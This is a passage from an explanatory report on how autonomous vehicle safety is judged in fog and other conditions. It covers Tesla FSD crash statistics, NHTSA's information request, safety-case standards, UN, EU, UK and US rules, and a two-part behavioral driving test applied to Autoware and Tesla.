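Tesla's overall safety figures could also hide a high collision rate in poor visibility. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the company's count of one major collision per 6,006,200 miles with FSD engaged (0.17 per million miles), against one per 660,164 miles for the average American driver (1.51 per million). If 1 percent of FSD's miles were in poor visibility and had 5 major collisions per million miles, they would add only 0.05 to the overall rate, and a rate of 0.12 on the remaining miles would give the published average. That average is therefore compatible with a collision rate in fog and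 glare more than three times that of the average driver in all conditions. The average driver is also a lenient baseline, since Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features had one major collision per 2,031,221 miles (0.49 per million).

In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for most of the quantities in the fog calculation above:

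- the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- the time from when an obscured view begins to when the system recognises it, warns the driver and disengages
- the number of times the visibility detector was right and wrong, including missed conditions and false alarms
- any loss of detection that resulted from updates meant to reduce false braking

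The agency also wants to know why, in 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a detector that works perfectly can fail to protect anyone if the driver doesn't notice the warning. Protection also depends on what drivers expect of the system, and the agency asked whether several public statements were accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

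The request for mileage is less useful for measuring robustness. Tesla has to break down its mileage by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so NHTSA could calculate an overall crash rate but not one for fog. This may be enough for a defect investigation, since the agency can act on a pattern of failures.

The definition of an FSD crash also affects the result. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact. For its investigation, NHTSA includes crashes where FSD was active at any time in the 15 seconds before impact. If FSD loses visibility and hands control to the driver ten seconds before a collision, only NHTSA counts the crash.

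Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of its 24 requests, including those about the nine crashes and changes to the system (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Answers about detection distances and the accuracy of the visibility detector remained due on 12 August. The investigation was still under way after mid-October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

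In late November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD, which it advertises as handling safety-critical cases 25 times better. The company hasn't defined the measure or its baseline, so readers can't tell from the claim whether the new version recognises fog earlier.

### Safety cases and release decisions

Developers build a safety case from several kinds of evidence to decide on a release. They rarely decide by comparing one crash rate with one threshold, because they need most of the evidence before they have driven enough miles to make that comparison.

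For fog, the main claim might be that the service keeps the risk acceptably low. The developer could divide it into smaller claims, for example that the car detects 98 percent of fog banks, slows until it can stop within the distance it can see, and finds a safe place to pull over. Track tests could support the first claim, braking calculations the second and recorded drives the third. Unlike a crash rate, this evidence can show that a claim is false before anybody gets hurt. But the claims may omit a hazard, and even many successful tests wouldn't reveal the omission.

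UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, but doesn't set a required crash rate. Developers choose and justify their own criteria, and use safety performance indicators to check whether the claims in the safety case still hold in service. If a safety case is based on the car missing 2 percent of fog banks, but it misses 10 percent, the case no longer supports driving where fog banks occur, even if there has been no crash.

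ISO 34502, from 2022, has the narrower purpose of providing a framework for choosing test scenarios and evaluating a system in them, including scenarios where something impairs the sensors. The test results could be evidence for one branch of a safety case, but the case would still need an argument that the scenarios cover the important situations.

Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety case that groups hazards by whether they come from the system's architecture, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, object that this approach evaluates subsystems individually, while an outside assessor needs to judge the whole car without access to its inner workings. They also note that most details of companies' testing protocols are not public.

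That second objection is more serious for decisions about conditions. A company can reasonably examine its own subsystems, and must do so to find the cause of a failure. But outsiders can't check whether Waymo required separate evidence for construction zones before it opened freeways. Its cars then repeatedly drove into such zones while the service was open to passengers, which is too late to be discovering a gap in the safety argument.

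### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the main legal systems rely mostly on qualitative standards. The few numbers in them apply to particular traffic situations or to the whole service, and none limits the crash rate in a condition such as fog.

| Rule or standard | Numerical criterion | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | No fixed crash rate | The use described in the safety case |
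| ISO 34502 | No fixed crash rate | Individual test scenarios |
| UN Regulation 157 | Reaction and braking of a model driver | Individual traffic situations on motorways |
| UN rules of 2026 | No fixed crash rate | The system within its ODD |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | 1 death per 10 million hours, as an indication | The service overall |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | None | Authorised vehicles, and road safety overall |
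| US federal safety standards | None for the quality of automated driving | Vehicle equipment and crash protection |

#### United Nations

The UN's approach combines several kinds of evidence, or "pillars". Assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management and safety case, check simulations, and observe tests on tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer monitors the cars in service and reports problems. The tests draw on a shared catalogue of scenarios. The approach uses several methods because each one misses something, but it doesn't specify how to combine a good result on the track with a poor one in simulation, so the approval authority has to use its judgement.

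UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping on motorways, is more specific. Its guidance includes a model of a careful driver who begins to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger and reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g. The system should avoid any crash that this driver could avoid, for example when another car cuts in. The model gives testers a clear pass mark for each traffic situation, but it doesn't account for the fact that a careful driver would already have slowed down in fog.

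#### European Union

The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting a general limit. It gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. At an average of 25 mph, 10 million hours is 250 million miles, so the criterion equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the American rate of 1.09 in 2013. A fleet would need to drive 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the criterion.

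Because the limit applies to the overall death rate, a service could meet it and still be very dangerous in a rare condition. If fog makes up 1 percent of the hours and the death rate elsewhere is half the limit, the rate in fog could be about 50 times the limit before the overall rate exceeded it ((1 − 0.99 × 0.5) ÷ 0.01 = 50.5).

#### United Kingdom

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim could apply to each condition separately. The second requires a comparison with what people would do without the vehicles, including the trips they would drive themselves. The government plans to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

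#### United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but no federal authority tests in advance how well the software drives. Tesla certified the Cybercab itself, and NHTSA began examining the evidence for that certification on the day commercial rides started, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The examination does not concern the car's crash rate. States can also require permits, as California does, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls. The American system therefore restricts operating conditions mainly after something has gone wrong.

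#### Positive risk balance

In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made a positive balance of risks a condition for licensing such systems. In terms of conditions, the criterion is:

sum over all conditions of (miles in the condition × (system's rate of harm − human rate of harm)) < 0

The fleet in the first table passes easily. If human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles in clear weather and 6 in rain, they would have 20 × 3 + 3 × 6 = 78 crashes over the fleet's clear and rainy miles. The fleet had 29. If it had 60 crashes in rain instead of 15, its total would be 74 and it would still pass, even though its crash rate in rain would be more than three times the human rate.

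Positive risk balance is a sensible minimum for permitting a service at all, but it doesn't justify allowing the service in every condition where its operator wants to run it. In this example, the regulator could keep the benefit in clear weather and close the service in rain, so the good record in clear weather doesn't justify accepting the bad record in rain. To decide about rain, the regulator has to apply the same comparison to rain alone and include the trips people would make instead if the service were closed.

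### A driving test in two parts

None of these rules gives an outside assessor a standard test of how well a car drives. In October 2026, researchers led by the University of Michigan proposed a two-part test that evaluates the car without examining its internal workings. The first part resembles a driving test for humans, and the second estimates a crash rate.

The Behavioral Competency Test covers basic skills such as reacting to a car that cuts in. The testers vary the distance and relative speed, and grade each case by comparing how hard the car must brake with recordings of human driving, which include 11,701 cut-ins. A high-risk case requires harder braking than 99 percent of those drivers used. The testers leave out trivial cases and those where no car could avoid a collision.

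To limit the number of test cases, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. They treat each passed case as covering a region with a radius of 1 ÷ risk, so difficult driving conditions require more cases. They then calculate a confidence level from how well the passed cases cover the whole range.

The reliability of that confidence level depends on the assumption about similar cases. In the cut-in example, the calculation sets the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. But the earlier experiments showed that autopilots can pass a hard test and fail an easier one. So 95 percent confidence here doesn't mean that the car has at most a 5 percent chance of having a dangerous flaw.

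The pass criteria are strict. The testers run each case three times, and one collision fails the case. One failed case fails the competency, and one failed competency fails the whole test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied this to Autoware.Universe, an openly available Level 4 system, in simulation. It passed 6 of 14 competencies:

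| Competency | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming vehicle entering the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Left-turning vehicle | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% | Fail |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% | Fail |
| Right-turning vehicle | 72 | 3% | Fail |
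| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Six others, including cut-ins and crosswalks | 286 | 0% | Pass |

The car could pass without driving naturally. In 93 percent of runs, it waited unusually long to proceed after a person had left the crosswalk. Liu and colleagues report such behaviour separately because excessive caution can cause others to hit the car from behind.

The pass rule also makes the result depend on the number of cases. A car with a 1 percent chance of a collision in each run would pass a set of 36 cases (108 runs) 34 percent of the time (0.99^108), but a set of 91 cases (273 runs) only 6 percent of the time. To compare competencies, a regulator would need the collision rates as well as the pass-or-fail results.

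In the second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives laps through simulated traffic with junctions and roundabouts. The simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and the researchers adjusted these errors until human-like traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. At critical moments, the simulator makes one other vehicle more likely to do something dangerous. Importance sampling then corrects the results for the extra danger.

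After about 3,500 laps, the estimated rate for Autoware was 0.00301 crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate. The test also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout after another vehicle edged into its path. Autoware's developers then fixed the fault. This part has no numerical pass mark. The human rate serves as a comparison, and a regulator would still have to choose the crash-rate limit and the confidence level.

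On a test track, Liu and colleagues also tested how a Tesla with FSD version 12.5.5 responded to a left-turning vehicle and to a person crossing away from a crosswalk, two of the competencies that Autoware had failed. The Tesla passed all ten cases. If these had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). They present the tests as a demonstration of the method rather than a full assessment.

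All of these tests assumed daytime, sunny or cloudy weather and a speed limit of 30 mph. For Autoware, the researchers also supplied the true positions of other road users, so the system didn't have to detect them. The results therefore describe decisions in good conditions and couldn't justify opening a service at night or in fog. To use the method for those conditions, testers would have to include the sensors, change the road friction and the behaviour of other drivers, and repeat both parts for each condition. They would also need cases in which fog begins during the drive, to test whether the car notices it.
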